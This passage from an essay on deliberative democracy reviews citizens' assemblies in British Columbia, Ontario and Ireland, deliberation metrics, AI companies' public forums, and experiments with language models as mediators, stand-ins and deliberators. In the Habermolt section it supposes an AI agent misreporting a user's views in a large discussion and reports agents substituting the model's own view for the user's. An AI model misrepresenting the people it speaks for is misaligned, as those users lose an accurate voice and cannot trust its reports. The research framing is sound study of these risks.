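The division between experts and public was also less clear than the essay implies. Karl Meyer, who ran the hospital, thought a branch good enough to attract able doctors would cost far more than the same service on the West Side. Calloway (1956), then president of the Chicago Medical Society's own South Side branch, opposed the hospital branch in *The lack of need for a Southside branch of Cook County Hospital*. Some of the opposition came from doctors, so a broader panel of them might have heard it before deciding.

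Banfield drew a different lesson. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he and the political scientist James Q. Wilson held that nobody can make a meaningful "expert decision" about where to put a hospital, except in fairly homogeneous communities, because any site helps some people and hurts others. If they are right, telling the experts about the integration campaign would have made them better informed, but the city would still have needed a way to decide between groups with conflicting interests.

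### Electoral reform in Canada

The provinces of British Columbia and Ontario each asked randomly selected citizens to choose a voting system, then put their choice to a referendum. In 2004, British Columbia's assembly of 160 members and a chair voted 146 to 7 to recommend a single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several legislators. In 2007, Ontario's assembly of 103 members and a chair voted 94 to 8 to recommend a mixed system in which extra legislators from party lists make the result more proportional.

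The 2012 essay reports that the British Columbia proposal "won 58 per cent" and the Ontario proposal 37 per cent, but does not mention that both failed. Each provincial government required 60 per cent of the total vote and majorities in 60 per cent of the electoral districts.

| Referendum | Proposal | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | single transferable vote | 57.7% | failed |
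| Ontario, 2007 | mixed member system | 36.9% | failed |
| British Columbia, 2009 | single transferable vote | 39.1% | failed |

Mansbridge and colleagues point to transmission, the link between an assembly and the public. The British Columbia assembly had communications staff for its own work but no budget to explain its recommendation to the public. The government sent out brochures, and most of the remaining explanation came from the press. British Columbia's newspapers were generally more favourable to the idea of a citizens' assembly than Ontario's, and spent more time, though still not much, explaining how it worked. Mansbridge and colleagues think the British Columbia government made a mistake by leaving transmission to the media.

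This may explain some of the gap, but the provinces also differed in other ways. Ontario's proposal included party lists, so its opponents could say that party leaders would choose some of the members. Voters in British Columbia had stronger reasons to be dissatisfied with the existing system. In 1996 the party with fewer votes had won the election, and in 2001 one party had taken 77 of 79 seats with 58 per cent of the vote. A dissatisfied public may have made newspapers more sympathetic to reform, rather than the other way round.

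Support fell by almost 19 points between the 2005 and 2009 referendums, although the province and the type of proposal were the same. Neither the province's lasting character nor the proposed voting system can therefore explain the 2005 result. People may have forgotten the assembly by 2009, but two other developments could also explain the fall. Publicly funded campaigns had argued for and against the change, and the 2005 election had produced a much stronger opposition, which made the old system look less unfair.

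The threshold for passing the proposal matters as much as the press coverage. In 2005 the proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but fell 2.3 percentage points short of the overall vote it needed. It would have passed under simple majority rule, even though the assembly's work reached the public poorly.

### Ireland: from assembly to law

Ireland's abortion reform went through more steps. In 1983 voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave a fetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's and ruled out abortion in almost all cases. In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a judge, which spent five weekends on the amendment. Parliament had committed in advance to sending the assembly's report to a committee, so politicians had to respond to it.

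| Stage | Question | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Assembly, April 2017 | do not keep the amendment in full | 87% |
| Citizens' Assembly, April 2017 | allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% |
| Parliamentary committee, December 2017 | repeal the amendment | 14 to 6 |
| Parliamentary committee, December 2017 | allow abortion up to 12 weeks without restriction as to reasons | 12 to 5 |
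| Lower house, March 2018 | let the referendum go ahead | 110 to 32 |
| Upper house, March 2018 | let the referendum go ahead | 40 to 10 |
| Referendum, May 2018 | replace the amendment | 66.4% |
| Lower house, December 2018 | pass the new abortion law | 90 to 15 |
| Upper house, December 2018 | pass the new abortion law | 27 to 5 |

The politicians followed some of the assembly's recommendations and rejected others, which is roughly the receptivity that Neblo and White ask for. A majority of the assembly's members wanted the constitution to give parliament explicit power to legislate on abortion, while the committee preferred plain repeal. After taking legal advice, the government put a clause like the assembly's to the voters. The committee also rejected the assembly's recommendation to allow abortion for serious but non-fatal fetal abnormalities.

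The assembly's effect is less clear. Public opinion had already been moving, especially after 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis in a Galway hospital whose staff had refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. In the national broadcaster's exit poll, about three quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. This suggests the assembly changed few voters' minds, although people may misremember their earlier opinions.

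The assembly more plausibly affected politicians. Irish party leaders had avoided the subject of abortion for decades because it divided their own members. Once 64 per cent of a group of seemingly ordinary citizens had backed abortion without restriction as to reasons, politicians could less easily treat the idea as extreme. If the assembly did have this effect, it made up for a defect in parliament by giving legislators a proposal they had been unwilling to make themselves. Testing this would require knowing what the government would have put to voters without the assembly.

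### Measuring systems

A measure that allowed comparison across many systems could help where case studies cannot. Researchers have tried to develop one by comparing the media across countries, tracing what passes between forums, and rating whole countries.

#### Mediated debate

Hartmut Wessler, a media researcher at the University of Mannheim, thinks theory alone cannot settle how much deliberation a system needs or how its media should divide it among themselves. A team led by Myra Marx Ferree compared how quality newspapers in the United States and Germany covered abortion. The American papers quoted more people without an organisational role and gave more space to everyday experience, while the German papers put somewhat more weight on complex arguments. Overall, the two groups of papers performed about equally well. Other research found that television news in more consensual political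 systems, such as Switzerland, tended to be more civil but contained fewer justifications than news in majoritarian systems, such as the United States.

A good system may thus combine its parts differently in different countries. Wessler notes that people know more about politics where public broadcasting is strong, and suggests that elsewhere other outlets, even satirical programmes, may have to inform people. Testing whether different types of media make up for one another would require comparing several types across several countries. Wessler knew of no study up to 2015 that did this, as researchers had compared either one type across countries or several types within one country.

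#### Transmission

Neblo and White propose conditions for transmission that could guide such a test, but these are theoretical, and Neblo and White do not measure any link. They add that a minipublic helps make decisions legitimate only if its conclusions reflect what the wider public would think after consideration and its report makes sense to both citizens and officials.

To study how an assembly's reasons reach legislators, a researcher could begin by listing the reasons in its report and looking for them in later debates. Suppose a report contains 20 reasons and 12 appear in a parliamentary debate, but newspapers had already printed 9 of those 12 before the assembly met. Only the other 3 could have come from the assembly alone, and even these might have reached legislators through lobbyists. Legislators can also repeat a reason without taking it seriously.

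#### Rating countries

The Varieties of Democracy project, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to rate countries on many aspects of democracy. Five questions concern deliberation: whether political leaders justify their policies with reasons, whether they appeal to the common good, whether they respect counterarguments, how widely they consult, and how wide and independent public discussion is. The project combines the answers into a score D between 0 and 1. It then combines D with a score E for the quality of elections:

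Deliberative democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × D + 0.5 × E^1.585 × D

A country with E = 0.8 and D = 0.9 scores about 0.72. If D falls to 0.5, the score falls to about 0.48.

These ratings cover many countries over long periods, so they are useful for spotting decline, but they are much less useful for testing the systemic approach. Most of the questions are about political leaders, and none covers whether reasons pass from the public to those who decide. A country could score well if it had thoughtful leaders and lively public discussion, even if neither influenced the other. Partisan heckling would lower the rating for respect even if it improved the scrutiny of ministers. Because the ratings always count such defects as losses, researchers can't use them to find out whether one forum's defects can benefit a system.

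### The Deliberative Reason Index

Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri and colleagues developed a more exact measure. Niemeyer used it to find that people's values and policy preferences often match better after a minipublic. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), which applies the measure to groups of language models, explains how it works. Before and after the discussion, participants rate statements about an issue, typically 20 to 40, and rank a smaller set of policies. The researcher then checks whether people who think alike about the issue also want similar policies, and people who think differently want different ones.

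For each pair of participants the researcher calculates two Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two people put things. Identical orders give 1, and reversed orders give −1. One correlation compares the pair's ratings of the statements (C) and the other compares their policy rankings (P). The index is

DRI = 1 − (2 / N) × the sum over all pairs of |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|,

where N is the number of pairs and ρ is the correlation between persons i and j. A score of 1 means that the two correlations match for every pair. Flechtner gives the lower limit as −1, but this holds only if the average gap between the correlations is at most 1. The largest possible gap is 2, so the formula allows scores down to −3.

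Suppose three residents of the invented smelter city rate four statements from 1 to 7.

| Resident | Smoke harms children | Jobs matter more than smoke | The owner cannot be trusted | The council can enforce filter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Worker | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Engineer | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The mother and the worker put the statements in nearly the same order. Each statement's rank differs by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (4 × 15) = 0.6. But they rank the options for the plant very differently. The mother's first choice is to close it, then to require filters, then to leave it alone. The worker's first choice is to leave it alone, then to close it, then to require filters. The engineer's first choice is to require filters, then to close it, then to leave it alone.

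During the discussion the worker realises that leaving the plant alone means relying on an owner he distrusts, and he moves closure to the top of his list. Nobody else changes their ranking, and all the ratings stay the same.

| Pair | Statements | Policies before | Gap before | Policies after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and worker | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mother and engineer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
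| Worker and engineer | −0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The average gap falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the index rises from 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, even though the three still disagree about what to do. Because agreement alone does not raise the index, it suits divided societies better than a count of how many people end up on the same side. It also differs from measures of how politely and fully people argue. Flechtner cites research in which respectful, well-run discussions did not improve people's reasoning.

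Niemeyer and colleagues tested the index on 19 deliberations about subjects such as climate policy, health care and constitutional reform. According to Flechtner, it reliably rose during successful ones. This is good evidence about what happens inside a forum, but the index measures groups rather than whole deliberative systems.

An organiser could raise the score by leaving someone out. Without the engineer, the only pair left would be the mother and the worker. Their gap after the discussion is 0.1, so the index would be 0.8 instead of 0.4. The calculation would no longer include the engineer's reasons. A system that excluded people in this way would fail the democratic function even though its forum's score improved.

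The scores of separate forums also cannot be averaged to get a score for both together. Suppose another group of three also scores 0.4. The six people form 15 pairs, 9 of which include one person from each group. If the average gap in those 9 pairs is 1, the average over all 15 is (6 × 0.3 + 9 × 1) / 15 = 0.72, and the combined index is −0.44. Members of each group understand their disagreements with one another, but not how members of the other group get from their beliefs to their preferences.

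A researcher could avoid the problem with averaging by surveying a random sample of the whole city. The survey would be a useful measure of how consistently residents reason, but it would not show which forums had helped or whether the council took any notice.

### Companies that consult the public

AI companies have also started to convene forums. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares the purposes, designs and outcomes of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. These projects are small, but they concern AI values directly. As with a citizens' jury, an assessor can ask who convened them, who took up the results, and what changed.

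| Convener | Who took part | What it fed into | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | about 1,000 Americans, who proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them | the training of a research model | Anthropic used one clause to train a model that it released |
| OpenAI, 2023 | members of the public recruited by ten teams with OpenAI grants | methods for collecting public views | OpenAI set up a team to work on public input, and in 2025 revised parts of its rules for model behaviour after a survey |
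| Meta, 2023 | about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | advice to Meta on generative AI | no binding change; Meta kept the decisions |
| Google DeepMind, published 2024 | four historically underrepresented groups in the United States | research on how to find out people's norms for AI | a published method, with no commitment about a product |

Anthropic's participants voted on short statements online and could not reply to one another, so they had less chance to deliberate than members of an assembly. Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and participants in their project discussed the issues in small groups. All four projects asked how AI should behave, but none let the public decide whether a company should build or release a model.

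#### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge such exercises by how much of a decision an organisation has handed over. It adapts the levels of autonomy that engineers use for self-driving cars. Its example is a set of rules about how far an AI may try to persuade people.

- L0: the company writes the rules alone.
- L1: the company asks for recommendations when it wishes, on a question that it has chosen, and interprets the answers.
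- L2: the participants write rules that are ready to use, and the company adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them under a procedure fixed beforehand.
- L3: the rules bind the company, as long as they are feasible.
- L4: the company commits itself to start such a binding process whenever a stated condition arises, such as the planned release of a certain kind of model.
- L5: people also decide democratically when and how to use these processes, under a system of checks and balances.

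A company can be at different levels for different decisions, but none of these four projects reaches L2. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic's exercise informed the development of its models, which matches L1. Meta's forum is also at L1, since Meta chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI's grants mainly paid for tools that somebody might later use at L1. Google DeepMind's study was research, so it is doubtful that it belongs on the scale.

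Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level is not always better, because an organisation that gives power to a weak process could bind itself to a bad decision. They would therefore also check the quality of the process, including whether participants represent the population, receive good information and can resist manipulation. They also ask whether the organisation can commit itself to the results, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it.

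The Canadian and Irish cases suggest that an assembly's level is a poor guide to its effect unless the surrounding system is also considered. The British Columbia assembly was at about L2, since the government had promised to put its proposal to a referendum under a rule set beforehand, but the law did not change. The Irish assembly was at L1, since it only advised, and the law did change. The system around the Irish assembly included a committee that had to respond, legislators who had to vote in public, a press that reported the arguments, and voters who could reject the result. A company that consults the public usually has none of these. Its managers can drop a recommendation without a vote, and users who object can do little except complain or leave.

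Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies can benefit from sharing power, because democratic processes cost them much less than belated compliance with regulation, forced reorganisation or the loss of public trust. This is a good reason for companies to take part, but also a reason for other people to be careful. A company with its own forum may find it easier to argue that legislation is unnecessary. That could take influence from lawmakers, who, unlike the company, can be voted out, much as the juries took some influence from British advocacy groups.

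*Recursive Public*, the report on one of the projects that OpenAI funded, recommends connecting future deliberations to outcomes that matter to participants, such as specific decisions, regulation or legislation. It also proposes automatically passing the output of one deliberation to the next. That could reduce the losses between forums, but it would also pass along any mistakes a summariser made.

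*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a public forum on AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) shared by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. A shared forum is harder for one company to steer and costs each company less. But it is also a mild form of tight coupling, because if the briefing materials omit a risk, the omission may affect the advice that all six companies receive.

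Governments may steer forums as well. The European Commission convened a citizens' panel on virtual worlds in 2023, and Belgium's presidency of the EU Council held one on AI in 2024. Researchers who studied both argue that the panels mostly built support for existing policy, which large technology companies had already influenced by lobbying. That policy may have shaped the panels' conclusions, although agreement between citizens and policy is not in itself evidence of steering.

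### Few cases and disputed boundaries

Researchers could compare more systems, but there may not be enough of them. Even if countries whose forums compensate for one another reached sound decisions 70 per cent of the time and other countries only 50 per cent, a researcher who observed one decision in each country would need about 93 countries in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The two groups together would include almost every country in the world, and many countries are not democracies. She could study several decisions in each country, but decisions made under the same parliament and press resemble one another, so ten from one country would give her less information than one from each of ten countries. She would also need a test of soundness that did not depend on her own politics.

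Randomisation would help test single links in a deliberative system. A government could send an assembly's report to households in randomly chosen districts and compare the votes there with those elsewhere. If British Columbia had done this in 2005, it would be much easier to tell how much transmission mattered. But nobody can randomly assign countries a free press or a trusted parliament, and the systemic approach is mostly about how such large parts work together.

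For the same reason, case studies must rely on imagined alternatives. Historians can look for evidence that favors one alternative over another, such as letters in which an Irish minister explains why he accepted the assembly's 12-week proposal or says he would have chosen something narrower. Such evidence can rule out some explanations of a case, but it seldom gives a reliable estimate of how often forums make up for each other's defects.

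Researchers also have to decide where a system begins and ends, and their verdicts depend on that choice. If an assessor draws the boundary around the British health service, the weakening of advocacy groups is a loss to the system. If she draws it around the whole country, the groups may have moved their campaigns to parliament or the newspapers, and the loss may be smaller or disappear. The choice of starting date matters too. If she starts the Irish story in 2016, the system took about two years to turn a citizens' discussion into law, but if she starts in 1983, when 66.9 per cent of voters approved the Eighth Amendment, it took 35 years to reverse the amendment, too late to help many of the women it had affected.

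## Experiments with AI in deliberation

Researchers who study deliberative systems have few countries to compare, but they can convene hundreds of small groups and randomly assign them to different conditions. Since 2024, several teams have run such experiments with language models. In some, a model mediates between people. In others, a model speaks for people who are absent, or several models discuss an issue among themselves. A model may do well in one of these roles and badly in another.

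### AI as a mediator between people

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground in small groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compare it to a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. It uses two models, both made by further training Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. One takes the opinions that group members have typed and generates many candidate statements for the group. The other predicts how each member would rank them. The system then counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement.

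Tessler and colleagues chose a counting rule that stops nearly identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose five residents of the invented smelter city use the system, and it writes one statement calling for closure and three very similar ones calling for filters. Two residents like closure best. The other three prefer any of the filter statements to closure, but each has a different favourite. If the system counted only first choices, closure would win with two votes against one for each filter statement, although most of the residents prefer filters.

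People then checked the predictions. Adults in the United Kingdom, in groups of about five, each spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They rated and ranked the machine's statements, wrote private criticisms of the winning one, and then ranked a revised set. Each question took about 15 minutes. Across all the experiments, 5,734 people took part.

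To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups. One member of each group, picked at random, acted as mediator after some training and was promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine wrote longer statements, and length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

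The result is solid but narrow. The human mediators were trained amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after hearing objections. A good professional who could revise might have done better.

In three further samples totalling 1,692 people, between 64 and 68 per cent preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one. People may like a statement more simply because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but only one version of the machine received them. Groups ranked that version's statements higher, so the content of the criticisms made a difference.

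Tessler and colleagues also measured how divided the groups were before and after. They subtracted the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. Groups that used the machine moved closer together, while groups whose members simply shared their opinions did not. One person changing sides can shift a five-person group's score by 40 points, so the finding depends on averages over many groups. Support for the majority's position grew, even though the revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group would justify.

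#### How much of this is deliberation?

The Habermas Machine is close to the ideal forum in some ways. Everyone has the same time to write, nobody can interrupt, and participants do not learn who among them is rich or important. But they never address one another. Ovadya and colleagues credit the rounds of criticism with pushing people beyond their first opinions, but still describe the process as "a very controlled form of deliberation". The mother in the polluted district could object to a group statement, but she could not ask the worker why he distrusts the owner.

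*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews Volpe's objection to the machine's goal of finding the statement that most people will endorse. Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition of the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as a goal around which people should organise discussion. This fits Habermas's claim that people who argue in earnest have already accepted certain rules.

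Flechtner makes a more practical objection. High rankings show that the machine can find wording that people with different starting points accept, but not whether those people now understand one another's reasons, because the machine may have found a phrase vague enough for everybody. He does not claim that the original result is wrong. He suggests giving participants the Deliberative Reason Index before and after they use the machine. The index measures whether people who think alike about an issue also want similar policies. This would be a good test and would cost little compared with the original experiments.

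*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler and some of the same colleagues, defends the project using James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of combining equality, mass participation and careful discussion. Elections give millions of people an equal vote but require little thought. Online forums can include many people and produce real discussion, but organised groups may dominate them. Deliberative polls combine equality with careful discussion, but only for a few hundred people. An AI mediator that works in seconds might ease this conflict. However, the experiments used groups of about five, so they provide evidence about equality and discussion but not about including millions.

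#### What the mediator implies

The Habermas Machine includes a small computed procedure, an election with predicted votes. The predictions work well enough for the machine to beat trained amateurs, which counts in favour of computing what people would accept. But they concern what five people will accept a few minutes after giving the machine their opinions. The machine's success therefore supports Leike's kind of proposal more than CEV, which would have to extrapolate much further.

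The experiments better support using AI as one part of a system. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes deliberation on online platforms as a loop in which people propose ideas, express attitudes to one another's ideas, and then see where the discussion stands. He places the Habermas Machine in the last step. People would still have to choose the question, supply the ideas and decide what to do with the statement it produces. In the experiments, researchers chose the questions, and no council or parliament had to respond to the answers.

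### AI as a stand-in for people

Deliberation takes up people's time even with a mediator, so some researchers have asked whether a model can predict a person's views well enough to take her place.

Two early results were encouraging. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project called Generative Social Choice, in which GPT-4 wrote new statements about abortion policy and predicted how each participant would judge them. Eighty-four per cent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Another team trained models on survey answers from the 2022 Brazilian election, and the models predicted people's choices between policies more accurately than political orientation did.

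An agent that stands in for someone in a discussion has a harder job, since it must argue and compromise as well as predict. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) explains a test proposed by Jarrett and colleagues, in which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome with the agent as it would have with the person. The test is strict in a small group but fairly easy to pass in a large one, where a single voice rarely changes the result. In a discussion among 500 residents, an agent could misreport the mother's views without altering the outcome, and she would still have reason to object. Neither of the two main experiments with stand-ins applied the test, so each measured faithfulness less directly.

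#### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website on which each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews the user and records her views in a free-text memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it thinks it knows her views. It writes an opinion for her there, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The site combines the rankings to choose one winning statement and recalculates whenever anything changes. Users can correct any of this at any time. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

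Low and colleagues could not directly observe whether agents represented their users faithfully, so they measured how similar the opinions in a discussion were. If agents convey each user's particular views, the opinions they express should vary about as much as those of people whom an agent has just interviewed on the topic.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity (1 = same direction of meaning) | Opinions |
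|---|---|---|
| Alone, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Alone, with an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Agents working from memory wrote more similar opinions than agents working from interviews on the topic. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions in one discussion opened with the same four words, although almost all the agents had a substantial record of their users' views. Agents with more text in memory wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic replaces the information it has about the user. The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who choose to sit through an interview may already hold more unusual views, though this would hardly explain the repeated opening words.

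Users could have corrected these opinions, but of the 91 people whose hosted agents had submitted any, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The right to correct an agent protects people only if they use it, and using it gets harder as the agent submits more opinions. A correction changes what the agent writes next, but the user has to find and fix each past opinion separately.

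Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using data from ten discussions. Two other language models estimated how often each agent would prefer a method's statement to the one a model writes in a single attempt, and rated each statement's specificity from 1 to 5.

| Method | Preferred to the single attempt (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Specificity (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
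|---|---|---|
| Vote among the agents, as on the site | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Single attempt, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

They conclude that a statement cannot be both widely acceptable and specific enough for a policymaker to use. This is plausible, since naming an actor and a deadline gives people something to reject. But the figures support the conclusion much less well for the Claude judge than for the other judge, because the Claude judge's results showed the specific statement to be nearly as popular as the agents' choice. Neither judge was a user, so it is unclear which one was right.

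#### Pluralistic agents

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents as stand-ins for people in discussions of AI policy. They began with simulated people, called personas, and gave each one an agent that interviewed it and then spoke for it in a group. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, every group finished at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. The researchers then gave the groups a task on which agreement is harder, dividing a fixed budget among four priorities.

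In the budget task, a persona's influence is scored by how closely the group's final split matches the one it wanted. Suppose a persona wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group settles on 25 per cent each. The differences add up to 40 points, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a score of 80. Across 5,947 discussions, personas had more influence if they told their agents to write at greater length or to be less cooperative. Stating preferences in numbers also increased influence, more so when the preferences were not exaggerated. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less.

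Someone who knew these results could gain influence by telling her agent to be long-winded and stubborn, even though every persona had one agent and every agent sent one message per round. The same problem would affect any computed procedure in which simulated people argue, because counting each person once does not give them equal influence.

In one experiment, 746 Americans tried three procedures in random order. In one they joined a discussion with four AI agents, in another an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion, and in the third a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated direct participation 7.6 on average, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single model 6.1.

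Anthis and colleagues report that the stand-in closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent matches a satisfaction questionnaire completed after each procedure. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for the direct comparison of the three procedures, and about 40 per cent for ratings during the discussions. The stand-in did better than the single model on every measure. However, direct participation was a fairly low standard of comparison, because it meant one person among four machines. When the researchers asked about a discussion with other humans, opinions divided evenly between that and sending an agent.

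Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they would not have said themselves. This is better evidence of faithfulness than Habermolt provides, because the participants judged their own agents. But most of them had only just given the interview, and dividing a budget among four priorities gives an agent few ways to misrepresent someone.

Participants preferred taking part directly, and differences in how accurate they thought their agents were explained almost none of this preference. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Lazar and Manuali argue that some parts of democratic life have value apart from their results, and that people should not automate those parts. The results fit that view, though participants may simply have found direct discussion more entertaining.

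People also changed their own budgets after each procedure, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The small difference might suggest that people lose little opportunity to reconsider when an agent takes their place. But the study had no group that answered the same question twice without either procedure, so some of the change in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency.

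#### What the stand-ins imply

These results are discouraging for a procedure that runs on its own. Leike's proposal relies on a page or two about each participant, and Habermolt suggests that more text may not make a model's account of people more individual. Designers might do better by training a model on recordings of how each participant deliberated, as Leike proposes, but neither experiment tried this.

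Agents have a clearer role in a deliberative system if people send them only to discussions they would otherwise miss, and only after an interview on the topic. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. They expect agents to be most useful where direct discussion is impractical, for instance when a company cannot show the public confidential information. But in those cases, users would also have the most trouble checking what their agents had agreed to.

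### AI as the deliberator

The strongest test of a computed alternative to human deliberation uses only AI participants. Flechtner reports 1,320 discussions, each among five language-model agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. In another 660 runs, the agents answered the survey behind the Deliberative Reason Index twice without any discussion, which showed how much their answers varied on their own. He compared the models with people in three ways.

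| Measure | Groups of models | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain on the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Spread of opinions at the start | about 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that spread | slight increase | −1.2 |

The models gave reasons and treated one another with respect about as well as people did, but their discussions hardly improved the fit between their beliefs and their policy preferences. The gain was 0.029 for agents that had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. It was smaller, and not reliably different from zero, for agents told only to deliberate. The models did best on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and scored lower on more contested subjects, such as health care reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner treats these differences as suggestive because the study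 covered only 12 topics.

The most likely explanation is that the agents already agreed before they began. Their opinions were about a third as varied as those of people in real assemblies, and in the transcripts they rarely defended incompatible positions. This matches the simulated groups of Anthis and colleagues, which immediately agreed on swarm policy. Groups that mixed models from different companies started with a spread of opinion of about 9.5, only half the human figure. A city that used several companies' models to avoid tight coupling would therefore gain only a little variety.

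Flechtner tried to create disagreement by giving agents different points of view. He sorted assembly members into five clusters by their answers, had a model describe each cluster, and gave each description to one agent to adopt. The spread of opinions rose to 27.7, well above that of real assemblies, but the index did not improve. He concludes that the models reversed the human pattern by adjusting their beliefs to fit their preferences. His figures support a weaker claim. Agreement about beliefs rose almost as much among the models (0.066) as among people (0.077), but only people came to agree more about policies (by 0.104).

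The method also gives small groups too much weight. On one topic, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each received one agent. A view held by one person in 29 was therefore represented by one agent in five. This makes the agents more extreme than a real assembly and may have made agreement on policy harder. The pilot was also small, with 60 discussions on three topics.

Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave the index's survey to 54 language models one at a time and compared them with 526 people from 24 deliberations. The models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34. According to Flechtner, people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. They consistently outperformed 23 of the models and were about level with the other 31. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they had already deliberated and the models had not taken part in or read any discussion. Pournaras, Majumdar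 and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, introduce a chapter in which Veri and others ask whether a model can hold a coherent view of the arguments in a discussion, and whether it weighs trade-offs in ways that match human deliberators.

Groups of models may also lose information as they talk. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracks individual facts through discussions among agents about moral dilemmas from Reddit and about news stories. In one set of results, the group as a whole kept 79 per cent of the crucial facts after the first round on the dilemmas and 66 per cent on the news, while individual agents kept only 35 and 27 per cent. These losses occurred within a single discussion, before anyone had to pass a report to another forum.

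#### What groups of models imply

These are the least favourable findings for a full computed procedure. The models did worst on health care and begging, and questions about AI values are contested in much the same way. A simulated assembly might also look convincing to an official who read the transcript, because its members would be polite, justify their positions and soon agree.

The evidence does not rule out that a computer could deliberate well. Flechtner tested ordinary models with two rounds of discussion, and nobody had trained them to imitate particular people or to deliberate. CEV also assumes a far more capable AI. But anyone who proposes to let today's models settle a question of value by discussing it would need to explain why these results do not apply.

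Flechtner would still use AI in assemblies. He distinguishes a tool, which helps people reason but leaves them to decide what counts as a good reason, from an "epistemic agent", whose conclusions carry weight of their own. AI serves as a tool when it translates, explains background information or prompts someone to consider a point she has missed. The distinction depends on how people treat the output, so the same AI could be a tool for a facilitator who checks its summary and an agent for a councillor who does not.

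### Which models, and what the experiments varied

| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | two further-trained versions of Chinchilla |
| Low and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash on the site; users' own agents could run on others |
| Anthis and colleagues, simulated people | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Mistral Large |
| Anthis and colleagues, real people | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
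| Flechtner | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 |

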